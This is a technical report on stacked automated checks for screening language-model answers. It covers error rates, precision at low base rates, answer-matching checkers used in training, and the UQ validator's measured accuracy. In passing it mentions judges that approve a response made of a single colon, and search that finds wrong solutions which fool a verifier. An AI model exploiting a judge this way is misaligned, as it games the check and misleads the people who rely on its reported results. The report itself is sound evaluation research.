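# Multi-stage validation of LLM answers: how stacked checks screen candidate answers, and how pass rates vary with model strength

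## What a validation pipeline does and how its errors are counted

A validation pipeline is a series of automated checks that screens answers from a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to save human reviewers time. An answer moves to the next check only if it passes the current one, and answers that pass every check go to the reviewers.

People build validation pipelines because models write answers far faster than experts can judge them, and many questions have no answer key. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) faced both problems in *UQ*, when they put 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, to a range of models. Answers to 144 of the questions passed their automated checks, but the experts they could find had judged only 91 of those when the paper came out.

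In this report, a candidate answer is a model's answer whose correctness is not yet known. The answer model writes it, and a verifier model is a language model used to judge it. Other authors call the answer model a "generator" and the verifier model a "validator" or "judge". A stage is one check in the pipeline, or one group of repeated checks.

### Is judging easier than answering?

A validation pipeline is based on the premise that judging an answer can take less work, or less skill, than producing it. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number takes a long search, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. Sudoku is also easier to check than to solve, as Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. But Wei also notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay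 can take longer than writing it.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that the number of right answers affects whether judging an answer is harder than producing one. If a question has exactly one right answer, anyone who can produce it can also check a candidate by comparing the two, so judging is never harder. If there are many right answers, judging can be harder. For example, someone asked to name two graphs with different structures can pick any two with different numbers of edges, but someone judging such answers must be able to assess any pair, including those whose differences are hard to see.

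The premise looks weakest for long proofs written in prose. A reader has to follow every line and fill in the steps the author skipped, and one bad line can invalidate the whole proof. Checking may take about as much work as finding the proof, and Wei makes the same point about reading other people's code. He adds that people can make checking easy by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests beforehand, but nobody can prepare an answer key for an unsolved question.

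There is some direct support for this on plain facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts and tracked how well they could recall a fact when asked and confirm it when shown. Across the models, the ability to confirm facts came before the ability to recall them. Nie and colleagues also measured a gap between judging and answering on very hard exam questions.

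The method goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), in which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem and had a specially trained verifier rank them. This helped about as much as making the model thirty times larger. Later researchers often skipped the special training and prompted general-purpose models to act as judges, as Lu, Teehan and colleagues did in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of 37 models.

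### What each check can catch

The simplest check covers only an answer's form. A program confirms that the answer is not empty or cut off and that it contains a final result in the required place. Lu and colleagues, for instance, discarded any output without a boxed answer. Such a check can pass an answer whose meaning is wrong. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, give the example of a database query that follows all the rules of the language but retrieves the wrong data. Form checks can also reject correct answers written in an unexpected notation. A program that compares a result with a known answer character by character may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. Gupta and Joshi (2026) open *Checking the Checkers*, their review of 58 studies of faulty checkers, with this case.

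The next check tests whether the answer is consistent with the question. Nie and colleagues use cycle consistency, in which a verifier model infers a question from the answer and compares it with the one the user asked. This can filter out answers that drift to a neighbouring topic or are so general that they would fit any question, but a wrong answer that addresses the user's question passes easily.

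A fact and logic check screens an answer for false statements, arithmetic errors and steps that don't follow. But the verifier model may lack the relevant facts too. Many of the wrong answers that passed Nie and colleagues' checks cited nonexistent references. A verifier can also fail after its facts are updated. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on changed facts, the models gave the new answer when asked, but confirmed both the old and new answers when shown them. A verifier model in that state would pass an outdated answer. A check for false statements would also pass an answer that contains only true statements but skips half the question.

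That last gap is one reason for a separate overall verdict, in which the verifier model decides whether the answer as a whole is accurate and complete. This is the broadest model-based check, but it tends to be lenient. According to Gupta and Joshi, most model judges err towards accepting answers. In one study they reviewed, researchers got judges to approve a response consisting of a single colon.

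The three model-based checks take roughly the same amount of compute, one or a few model calls each, so designers can repeat them. Under a unanimous vote, the pipeline accepts an answer only if every repeated judgment accepts it. This helps catch errors that the verifier model detects some of the time, but not errors that it accepts every time. Cai and colleagues explain in statistical terms that more sampling reduces random variation but can leave a shared systematic error unchanged. Cobbe and colleagues reported a similar problem in 2021. Their results improved up to about 400 sampled solutions per problem and then got worse, which they attributed to the search finding wrong solutions that fooled the verifier.

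Execution and formal proof replace the language model's judgment with a mechanical check. A computer runs the answer's code against tests, or a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Running these checks can take little compute, but writing the tests or translating the question and argument into formal language takes more work. Tests can't detect errors in cases they leave out. A formal proof covers every case, but only for the statement as it was formalized. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes how a translation can omit a condition or replace integers with natural numbers, so that the resulting proof is valid but proves a different theorem.

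*Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an audit of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, separates three questions that people tend to confuse: whether the formal statement follows from the axioms, whether the checking software works properly, and whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Someone has to read the statement to answer the third question.

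Human review comes last because it costs the most. Only a human reviewer can judge whether an answer is useful to the person who asked for it. Reviewers also make mistakes, and people make them when writing answer keys too. Gupta and Joshi note that errors affect 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems. Still, nearly every accuracy figure for an automated check depends on human labels or an answer key written by people, so the rest of this report has to use human judgment as a stand-in for the truth.

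### Counting the errors of one check

Three numbers describe a single check in use. The base rate, *p*, is the share of candidate answers that are correct before any check. The true-accept rate, *t*, is the share of correct answers that the check accepts; many papers call it recall or the true positive rate. The false-accept rate, *f*, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Some papers, such as *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), report the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejects, which is one minus *f*.

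The pass rate is the share of all candidate answers, right or wrong, that get through. Correct answers make up a share *p* of the pile, and a fraction *t* of them pass. Wrong answers make up the remaining 1 − *p*, and a fraction *f* of them pass. So:

pass rate = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which is the number that matters to a reviewer facing a stack of survivors:

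precision = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

This arithmetic also applies to medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the pass-rate formula for model judges and credits the estimator built on it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use a check with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3 as their running illustration. These values are not far from real ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier model with a true-accept rate of about 0.84 and a false-accept rate of about 0.34 on a set of competition mathematics problems. We can apply the illustrative check to 1,000 candidate answers in two cases, one where half of them are correct and one where only one in twenty is.

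| Of 1,000 candidate answers | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the check | 500 | 50 |
| Correct and accepted | 450 | 45 |
| Wrong and accepted | 150 | 285 |
| Pass rate | 60% | 33% |
| Precision | 75% | 14% |

The check has the same error rates in both columns. In the right-hand column, it passes 30% of the 950 wrong answers (285) and 90% of the 50 correct ones (45), so about six in seven of the answers that pass are wrong.

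The ratio of right to wrong answers among the survivors equals the ratio in the original pile multiplied by *t*/*f*. This check triples the ratio, so a pile with one right answer for every nineteen wrong ones ends up with three for every nineteen. For even half of the survivors to be correct, the check would need a *t*/*f* of nineteen. If *t* stays at 0.9, the false-accept rate has to fall from 30% to below 5%.

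The same thing happens with real tools. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests verifiers that look for made-up references in papers, so here "accepting" means flagging a reference as fake. At a realistic base rate of about 2% fakes, the best independent verifier, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a precision of only about 16%. This gives a *t*/*f* of roughly nine, three times the ratio for the check in the table. Fewer than one in 35 flags from the most aggressive tools was correct, even though these tools caught at least 87% of the fakes.

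This is why Nie and colleagues designed their pipeline mainly to keep false accepts down. They also worried that a hard question can look easy, so a model may write a plausible wrong answer and a verifier model may approve it. But strict checks can also reject correct answers. When correct answers are this rare, each one rejected is a real loss, and it goes unnoticed because nobody reads the rejected answers.

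Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, hides most of this. At a base rate of 0.05, a "check" that rejects everything is 95% accurate. The check in the table gets 71% of its verdicts right, so on this measure it loses to doing nothing, despite finding 45 of the 50 correct answers. Researchers have several ways around the problem:

- Davidson and colleagues subtract the score that a verifier would get by always giving the more common verdict.
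- Zhou and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of *t* and 1 − *f*, which is 0.8 for this check whatever the base rate.
- Lu and colleagues subtract the base rate from the precision and call the result verifier gain. Here it is 25 percentage points in the left-hand column and about 9 in the right-hand one.

### What a pass rate can and can't reveal

All of those measures need labelled answers. Without an answer key, a pipeline by itself produces only a pass rate, which Lee and colleagues show can be a misleading score for the answer model. With the error rates used above, the pass rate overstates the share of correct answers whenever the true share is below 75%. In the right-hand column, a twentieth of the answers are correct, but a third pass.

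If someone knows *t* and *f*, they can run the formula backwards:

base rate = (pass rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

For the right-hand column, that gives (0.33 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 0.05, the correct value. But *t* and *f* have to be estimated from a sample of answers that people have judged, and small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. Lee and colleagues calculate that, at these error rates and a pass rate of 0.3, it takes about 200 labelled answers to get a confidence interval narrower than 0.1. An interval that wide helps little when the quantity being estimated is around 0.05.

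Comparing two answer models is harder still, because the false-accept rate *f* depends on what kind of wrong answers a model writes. Suppose a newer model raises the pass rate from 33% to 36%. It may have doubled the share of correct answers from 5% to 10%, with the check working as before, in which case precision would be 25%. Or it may be right exactly as often as the old model but write slightly more convincing mistakes, raising *f* from 30% to 33%. Precision would then be 12.5%, a little worse than before. Because the pass rate is 36% in both cases, people have to judge a sample of the new model's answers to find out which one applies.

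## Format and rule checks: compiler tests and answer matching in training

Designers of validation pipelines usually put the checks that need the least compute first, such as compiling a file or comparing two numbers, so that the verifier model has to judge only the remaining answers. These checks give the same result every time, but they also make mistakes, mostly different ones from a model judge's.

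### Compile, run, then judge

In *LLM4VV*, Sollenberger, Patel and colleagues (2024) built an early pipeline of this kind to screen model-written tests for compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run. The tests covered OpenACC and OpenMP, two sets of instructions that programmers add to code to make it run in parallel. To pass, a file has to compile, then run without returning an error code, and then be judged a valid test by the coding model deepseek-coder-33b.

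To measure the pipeline, they took tests that people had written and damaged a random half of them. They deleted an opening bracket, used an undeclared variable, removed or swapped a key instruction, cut the last block of code, or replaced the whole file with unrelated code. For the experiment they let every file through all three steps and worked out afterwards which ones the pipeline would have stopped. That way they could compare the judge and the pipeline on the same files. These rates follow from their counts, using the first of two prompts they tried for the better-informed judge:

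| | OpenACC: valid accepted | OpenACC: damaged accepted | OpenMP: valid accepted | OpenMP: damaged accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, code only | 88% | 75% | 39% | 58% |
| Judge, with compiler and run output | 92% | 34% | 93% | 41% |
| Whole pipeline | 79% | 18% | 92% | 7% |

(The top row comes from an earlier set of files, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other two.)

The judge performed very poorly when it saw only the code. It approved 110 of 125 OpenACC files with a missing bracket and 49 of 51 "OpenMP" files that contained no OpenMP. Adding the compiler's output to the prompt helped a lot, but the judge still approved 35 of 146 OpenACC files with a missing bracket. The pipeline stopped all 146. This is a good reason to end the process when a file fails to compile, rather than only passing the error message to the judge as advice.

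Sollenberger and colleagues reported their results by type of damage rather than by stage, but subtraction gives a rough estimate of what each stage caught. Of 891 damaged OpenACC files, the better-informed judge rejected 589. Compiling and running the files caught another 142 that the judge would have accepted. The remaining 160 passed every check, and 138 of those were missing their last block of code. Such a file can still compile and run without errors while no longer testing what it should.

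The mechanical steps also rejected 115 valid OpenACC tests that the judge had accepted, so overall accuracy rose only from 79.0% to 80.5%, even though the false-accept rate nearly halved. They rejected only one such OpenMP test. The compiler may explain part of the difference, because the team kept only OpenMP files that they expected their compiler to support fully, and they describe no such filter for OpenACC.

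If only one file in twenty were valid, these error rates would give a precision of about 19% for OpenACC and 42% for OpenMP. Actual precision may be even lower, because most mistakes a current model makes are much subtler than a deleted bracket.

### Matching an answer against a key

In reinforcement learning for mathematics, a model attempts each problem many times, a program rewards the attempts that match a known reference answer, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Because there is an answer key, the checker only has to decide whether two expressions mean the same thing. It usually does this in three steps:

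1. **Extraction.** The program finds the final answer in the response, typically inside a box that the model has been told to use.
2. **Normalisation.** It strips out differences that shouldn't matter, such as extra spaces and typesetting commands.
3. **Comparison.** It tests whether the result equals the reference, as text, as a number or as an algebraic expression.

Each step can cause the checker to reject a correct answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a checker that marks 12/36 wrong because the key has 1/3. The checker extracts the answer correctly but doesn't reduce the fraction before comparing it with the key. Different units can cause the same problem, as with "3 hours" and "180 minutes", an example from Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) in *From Accuracy to Robustness*.

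Programmers often deal with this by chaining several comparisons and accepting the answer if any of them succeeds. Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Aryabhata 2*, describe a chain of this sort, which they used to train a model for Indian engineering and medical entrance exams. It tries matching text first, then numbers, then symbolic equivalence. Each comparison added to such a chain can rescue correct answers, but it can also let in wrong ones. Their numeric rule accepts an answer *a* against a reference *b* when

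|*a* − *b*| ≤ max(0.01 × max(|*a*|, |*b*|), 0.01)

A number passes if it is within about 1% of the reference or within 0.01 of it. Taken literally, this rule treats any two positive numbers below 0.01 as equal, so an answer of 0.005 would match a reference of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹, the charge of an electron in coulombs.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four checkers on 4,990 reference answers that a program had rewritten without changing their meaning, so every rejection was a mistake. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The two lowest scores came from two settings of the same software library, which disagreed with each other on half of the rewrites. Difficult mathematical notation was a minor cause of failure. Under the library's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of failures, and a full stop after a correct answer could get it rejected.

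One of the four checkers accepted every correct rewrite it could read, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of the correct rewrites. A pipeline that counts a crash as a rejection would lose those answers. The same checker allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 when the reference was 10,000. Xin found that it rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one it could read when the reference was 10,000 or more. Real models don't produce her rewrites in equal proportions, so these figures show which errors a checker can make but don't measure how often it makes them in training.

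### Error rates of rules and models

Rule checkers rarely accept wrong answers from actual models. Huang and colleagues tested three popular checkers on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. However, the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models reassess 226,000 responses that a rule checker had marked wrong. Both models judged 38.5% of these rejected responses correct, and when the researchers read 200 of those, they disagreed with only one. The most common cause of the checker's errors was ordinary language in the answer or the answer key, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval written as an inequality. The researchers sampled about a million responses in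 total, so the checker probably rejected a tenth or slightly more of all correct answers.

Model-based checkers vary much more. Gupta and Joshi collected error rates from several studies, and two of their examples show opposite patterns. The table adds two more models from one of the original papers.

| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Tested on | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
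| Rule checker | 0% | 10.4% | MATH-500 | Cai and colleagues |
| Model verifier | 33.6% | 16.2% | MATH-500 | Cai and colleagues |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | GSM8K, with altered numbers | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6% | 32.4% | GSM8K, with altered numbers | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 53% | 23.3% | APPS programs, with added bugs | El Mansouri and colleagues |

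The MATH-500 figures, which cover 500 competition problems, come from a 2025 paper by Cai and colleagues, as reported by Gupta and Joshi. The model verifier is the one mentioned earlier, whose error rates are close to those of the illustrative check. The other three rows come from *Noise-corrected GRPO* by El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025). They tested reward models, which are trained to score solutions, and used a cutoff to turn each score into a yes or no.

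At a base rate of one in twenty, the model verifier's rates would give a precision of about 12%, and AceMath's would give about 62%. I wouldn't draw strong conclusions from that gap.

El Mansouri and colleagues made their wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones, and the resulting inconsistent solutions may be easier to reject than mistakes a model makes by itself. Raising the cutoff reduces false accepts but also rejects more correct answers.

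In training, researchers can partly compensate for a strict or lenient checker. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each verdict *r*, which is 1 for accept and 0 for reject, with (*r* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*). This is the base-rate formula applied to one verdict at a time. With AceMath's rates, an accepted answer earns about 1.67 and a rejected one about −0.03, so rewards average 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. With this correction, a small Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K after training rose from 52.5% to 59.2%. A screening pipeline can't benefit this way because it must decide which individual answers reviewers see.

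Another option is to combine the two kinds of checker. Huang and colleagues ran the rules first, then used a model to check only the answers that the rules had rejected. This raised the share of correct answers accepted by about three percentage points and kept precision above 98%. An answer needs only one approval under this method, rather than approval at every stage as in a validation pipeline, so the model's false accepts add to those of the rules. That works when the rules have already approved most of the correct answers, but the difficult ones then depend on the model's judgment, and some model judges accept even empty or irrelevant text.

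### Format failures in stronger models

There is little evidence on whether format failures vary with the strength of the answer model. The best comes from Huang and colleagues, who ran one rule checker on answers from four models. The checker recognised about 92% of the correct answers from the two stronger models, a clearly smaller share than for the two weaker ones. They attribute this to stronger models solving harder problems, whose answers take more complicated forms.

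If that holds more widely, rule checks understate how good strong models are and can't explain why strong models' answers get further through a pipeline. But four models is a small sample, and the two stronger ones also differ in how they were trained and how long they reason before answering. The effect could come from writing style as much as from strength.

A second hint comes from Xu and colleagues, who trained two models and found that the share of problems with at least one wrongly rejected answer rose during training to 46.7% for one and 50.5% for the other. They suggest that the models were exploring more varied answer formats. However, the share is cumulative, so it would have risen even if the checker's error rate had stayed the same. Neither study shows whether stronger models leave fewer answers empty, cut off or unboxed, the faults that the simplest format checks detect.

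### Trying until something matches

Rastogi and colleagues also had to check the answer key, because some answers in their company's question bank were wrong. They had GPT-OSS-120B solve each question and a second model judge whether its final answer matched the key. The first attempt matched the key for about 80% of the questions. For the rest, they generated four new attempts and accepted the key if any of them matched, which confirmed another 8%. Sixteen more attempts at the remaining questions confirmed another 4%. They dropped the last roughly 8% and kept 1.25 million questions.

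The extra attempts rescue hard questions. If the model finds the correct answer only 10% of the time, one attempt will usually miss it, but 21 attempts will hit it at least once 89% of the time. The trouble is that wrong keys get 21 chances too. If each attempt has a probability *q* of landing on the wrong answer in the key, the chance of at least one match is

1 − (1 − *q*)²¹

For *q* = 2%, that is 35%. A model that guesses at random on a four-option multiple-choice question will match any key, right or wrong, more than 99% of the time.

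The late confirmations are also the least trustworthy, because easy questions with correct keys are confirmed first. If 5% of all keys are wrong and the first attempt confirms none of them, they make up a quarter of the questions that go on to the second round. For training data, some leftover errors may be acceptable if hard questions are kept, but an answer that needed 21 attempts has much weaker support than one confirmed on the first.

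The same arithmetic applies to repeated judgments of one answer. Run the illustrative check from earlier (*t* = 0.9, *f* = 0.3) three times, and assume that its errors are independent:

| Rule | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Ratio *t*/*f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Any of three accepts | 99.9% | 65.7% | 1.5 |
| All three accept | 72.9% | 2.7% | 27 |

Accepting any answer that gets at least one approval halves the ratio, and requiring a unanimous vote multiplies it by nine. Real judges repeat many of their mistakes, so requiring unanimity helps less in practice.

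Generating new answers until one passes can also make a pipeline more lenient, even if its checks stay the same. With the same check and an answer model that is right 5% of the time, each attempt has a 33% chance of passing. After ten attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 98%, but the first answer to pass is still correct only 14% of the time, the same as with a single attempt. *ROC-N-Reroll* gives a general proof that accuracy under this kind of resampling depends on the verifier's trade-off between true and false accepts. Cobbe and colleagues found in 2021 that picking the answers a verifier scores highest from a larger pool also has limits. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* found that search guided by a verifier did better than plain repeated sampling when samples were few, but worse as their number grew.

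Even when the key is correct, answer matching doesn't check the steps that led to the answer. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* reports solutions with correct final answers but flawed reasoning across different models and datasets, and drawing more samples did not fix the problem. Such flaws may not matter on an exam question, but they do on an open question, where reviewers have no key and must judge the answer by its reasoning alone.

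## The Unsolved Questions validator: three stages and their measured accuracy

An open question usually has no answer key to match or code to run, so Nie and colleagues built the validator for UQ (short for Unsolved Questions) entirely from language model prompts. They wanted checks that would work on all 500 UQ questions, which range from number theory to half-remembered science fiction stories. More reliable checks exist, such as proof checkers for mathematics and conservation laws for physics, but each applies only to some fields.

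### Three checks, three verdicts each

The default validator uses o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. It puts each answer through three stages.

In the first stage, cycle consistency, o3 infers a question from the answer. A second prompt then checks whether that question matches the original in core topic and requirements, and whether the answer gives the type of information the user wanted.

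The second stage is the fact and logic check. Its prompt instructs the judge to look for wrong dates, numbers and formulas, faulty reasoning and misleading explanations. The judge is told to be strict about errors, but also "When unsure, lean toward accepting statements". That instruction may be one reason invented references got through, since the judges weren't models built for searching the web and would often have been unsure whether a cited paper existed.

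The last stage is the correctness check, which has the strictest prompt. The judge must work out at least a partial solution itself and compare the answer with it. It must reject an answer that is incomplete, lacks detail, contains any error or merely reports that the problem is open. The threshold for acceptance is 95%, although puzzles get some leeway on completeness.

Each stage is a unanimous vote of three verdicts, so an answer that gets through has collected nine approvals.

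### Two answers that failed

One of the 500 questions asks when and where the first overland road between Sweden and Finland was built. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that the route went around the northern end of the Gulf of Bothnia, through Tornio. It said the road developed gradually from older tracks, had origins in the 17th century, and was an official post road by the 18th.

This answer is clearly about the right road, and it passed the first two stages, with six approvals from o3. At the third stage o3 rejected it. The first verdict there was that the Tornio route was the only plausible one and the outline matched the historical record, but the answer gave no firm date or supporting documents. The verdict listed two documents the answer could have used, a 1622 regulation on roadside inns and a 1636 postal decree.

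The next prompt was "Think twice about your judgment. Are you still confident in your assessment?" o3 repeated its objection in fewer words, then repeated it again in a two-sentence third verdict. Because an answer needed a unanimous vote to pass, the first rejection was already enough to fail it.

A human reviewer approved this reasoning. But o3 rejected the answer for being vague, not for being wrong, and someone who had found only a little evidence might have welcomed it.

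In another published example, o3, acting as judge, rejected its own proof at the second stage. The proof assumed that any bounded continuous function can be approximated everywhere, to within any given error, by functions that are zero outside a limited region. The judge's counterexample was the constant function 1 on the number line. Any function that is zero outside a limited region differs from it by 1 everywhere outside that region.

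The objection is correct. But o3 also rated the earlier steps "essentially correct", missing a gap in the first, which establishes an equation for large radii and then applies it to radii shrinking to zero. The gap is easy to fill, and the repaired steps settle a narrower version of the question, which the asker had raised as a possibility. Rejecting the answer therefore held back a partial result that a reviewer might have been able to use.

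### Results with the answer key withheld

To measure the validator's error rates, Nie and colleagues needed very hard questions with known answers. They used Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 closed-ended questions across dozens of academic subjects. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, describes the exam.

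They took the text-only questions, removed the multiple-choice ones and drew 500 at random. For the main comparison, five models each answered a different 100 of them: o3, the smaller OpenAI models o4-mini and o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judges saw each question and the model's answer, but not the answer key.

About 65 of the 500 answers were correct, a base rate of 13%. The counts and false-accept rates below are calculated from percentages that Nie and colleagues published. Some counts may be off by one or two because a few verdicts seem to be missing from some runs. The "plain prompt" asks only whether the answer is correct.

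| Judge and method | Accepted | Correct among them | Precision | True-accept rate | False-accept rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | n/a | 0% | 0% | 87.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, plain prompt | 445 | 59 | 13% | 91% | 89% | 21.6% |
| o3-mini, plain prompt | 441 | 63 | 14% | 97% | 87% | 24.0% |
| o3-mini, three stages | 385 | 61 | 16% | 94% | 74% | 34.4% |
| o3, plain prompt | 246 | 51 | 21% | 78% | 45% | 58.1% |
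| o3, correctness prompt, asked once | 146 | 32 | 22% | 50% | 26% | 70.6% |
| o3, three stages | 71 | 22 | 31% | 34% | 11% | 81.7% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stages each | 40 | 16 | 40% | 25% | 6% | 85.4% |

Accuracy is again the wrong column to read, since even the best pipeline (85.4%) scored below rejecting everything (87%). It also makes some of the improvements look bigger than they were. When o3 got the correctness prompt instead of the plain one, its accuracy rose by more than 12 percentage points. Most of that came from rejecting more answers of every kind, and precision barely moved. Similarly, Nie and colleagues report that the three stages raised Claude's accuracy from 21.6% to 73.2%, but its true-accept rate fell from 91% to 16%. (The table leaves this row out because its percentages don't fit 65 correct answers out of 500.)

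Precision and the true-accept rate are more informative. With the plain prompt, Claude accepted 91% of the correct answers and 89% of the wrong ones, so its verdict was almost useless for telling them apart. The three-stage o3 pipeline was about three times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one, and the two-model pipeline was about 4.5 times as likely. At this base rate, that ratio would have to reach 6.7 for half of the accepted answers to be correct.

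A reviewer reading the 500 answers at random would go through nearly eight for each correct one, compared with about three among the answers that passed the o3 pipeline and two and a half among those that passed the two-model pipeline. But the o3 pipeline discarded about two-thirds of the correct answers, and the two-model pipeline discarded about three-quarters.

These samples are small, though. With 22 correct answers out of 71, a 95% confidence interval for the precision runs from about 21% to 43%. For 16 out of 40, it runs from about 26% to 55%. The two-model pipeline is probably more precise, but the size of its advantage is quite uncertain.

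### More verdicts and more judges

The answers o3 accepted were more often correct with three verdicts per stage than with one or five. With one verdict per stage, it accepted about 112 answers, of which 27 were correct (24%). With three, it accepted 71, of which 22 were correct (31%), and with five, it accepted 61, of which 16 were correct (26%). Going from three to five removed six correct answers and only four wrong ones.

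A difference of ten answers could easily be luck, so this doesn't prove that five rounds are worse, but it does show that designers can't count on extra rounds to improve precision. Nie and colleagues note that their validators have no adjustable threshold, unlike a model that gives each answer a score. A designer who wants a stricter validator has to add checks and test their effect.

The paper is also inconsistent about how o3 produces its repeated verdicts. The notes to the results table describe three separate samples, which would mean that o3 starts afresh each time, but the main text and published examples describe iterated reflection, in which o3 receives its previous verdict and reconsiders it.

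The counts fit reflection better than separate verdicts. When o3 gave three separate verdicts using only the correctness prompt, all three were favourable for 55 answers. A pipeline ending with that stage should pass roughly 55 at most, but it passed 71. With reflection, the correctness check alone passed 117, so the earlier stages could have reduced the number to 71. A judge that has just read its own verdict is not giving an independent second opinion.

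Adding other models improved precision only when the rule for accepting answers was strict. When five models judged correctness by majority vote, they accepted 328 answers, of which 59 were correct. This 18% precision was lower than o3's alone with the same prompt. Judges like Claude and o3-mini accepted most answers, so they could outvote a stricter judge. Requiring all five to agree raised precision to 25%, and a debate between three models gave about the same. The 40% in the last row of the table came from requiring answers to pass all three stages with both o3 and Gemini.

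### Judging compared with answering

Nie and colleagues justify the approach with evidence that models judge answers more accurately than they produce them. On the exam questions, o3 answered about 20% correctly, but about 65% of its verdicts on other models' answers were right. Accuracy in judging also rose faster than accuracy in answering from o3-mini to o4-mini to o3, although the trend was noisier when they included two more models.

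The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because a coin flip gets half of the yes-or-no verdicts right, whereas a random guess at an exam answer is almost always wrong. Most of the answers were wrong, so rejecting all of them would have scored well above 65%.

Part of the rise also comes from stricter judging. With the plain prompt, o3-mini accepted 441 answers and o3 accepted 246, and accepting fewer answers by itself improves accuracy when 87% of the answers are wrong. Balanced accuracy removes that advantage. By this measure, o3-mini scores 55% and o3 about 67%, where 50% is chance, so o3 is the better judge and its verdicts carry some information. But these figures don't show that judging a hard answer is easier than producing one.

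The problem persists with newer models. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a way to combine several verifiers without labelled data, tested how well different methods could pick one answer out of 50 on 649 questions from the same exam. Picking at random gave a correct answer 52.1% of the time. The best single verifier, chosen with hindsight, was GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, which reached 53.5%. The new method reached 54.3%, and averaging the verifiers did slightly worse than chance. The test excluded questions with no correct response, so a perfect judge could have scored far higher.

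Better answerers weren't always better judges, either. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than o3 but judged answers less accurately when both used a simple prompt. In the three-stage pipeline, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged much more accurately than o3-mini, even though o3-mini was better at answering. The second comparison calls for some caution because the accuracy measure again favors strict judges. Claude's pipeline rejected most of the correct answers, while o3-mini's kept 61 of the 65.

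### Favouritism and unstable rankings

A judge may also overrate some models' answers more than others'. Nie and colleagues measured this for each pair of judge and answer model by subtracting the share of answers that were correct from the share that the judge accepted. With simple prompts, Gemini overrated its own answers far more than those of other models. OpenAI's models overrated one another's answers, and Claude overrated every model's. The problem was smaller with o3 than with o3-mini, but it remained.

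The measurements don't show why this happens. A judge might favour a familiar style, or it might have learned the same falsehood that led a related model to the wrong answer. Either would make a pipeline more lenient when its judge and answer model are related.

The three-stage o3 pipeline removed most of the overrating and did not clearly favor OpenAI's models. This is encouraging for fairness between models, but it is weaker evidence that the individual verdicts are right. The pipeline accepted about 14% of all answers, close to the 13% that were correct, yet only 22 of the 71 accepted answers were correct. The totals nearly match because the 49 wrong answers it accepted happened to be nearly balanced by the 42 correct answers it rejected.

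If only 2% of the answers were correct, a pipeline with the same error rates would accept about 12% of all answers, six times the share that is correct.

A poor validator may also rank the answer models in the wrong order. Nie and colleagues ranked five answer models using six validators, and the order changed from one validator to the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini and o3-mini each came first under at least one validator. The rankings changed with no clear pattern as the validators got better, and only the strongest, the o3 pipeline, reproduced the answer key's order.

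Unsolved questions have no answer key to show which validator ranks the models correctly, so Nie and colleagues warn against building leaderboards from validator verdicts alone. The same caution applies when a stronger model's answers pass more stages of a pipeline, because a different judge might have ranked the models differently.

### How far the exam results carry over

The exam is only a stand-in, so the team also tested the validators on 30 Stack Exchange questions that had known answers but otherwise met the criteria for the UQ set. The pattern of accuracy was similar, with no further tuning. This support is useful but modest, because each question accounts for more than three percentage points and the team had also used this set to guide the validators' design. Answered questions may also be easier than unanswered ones.

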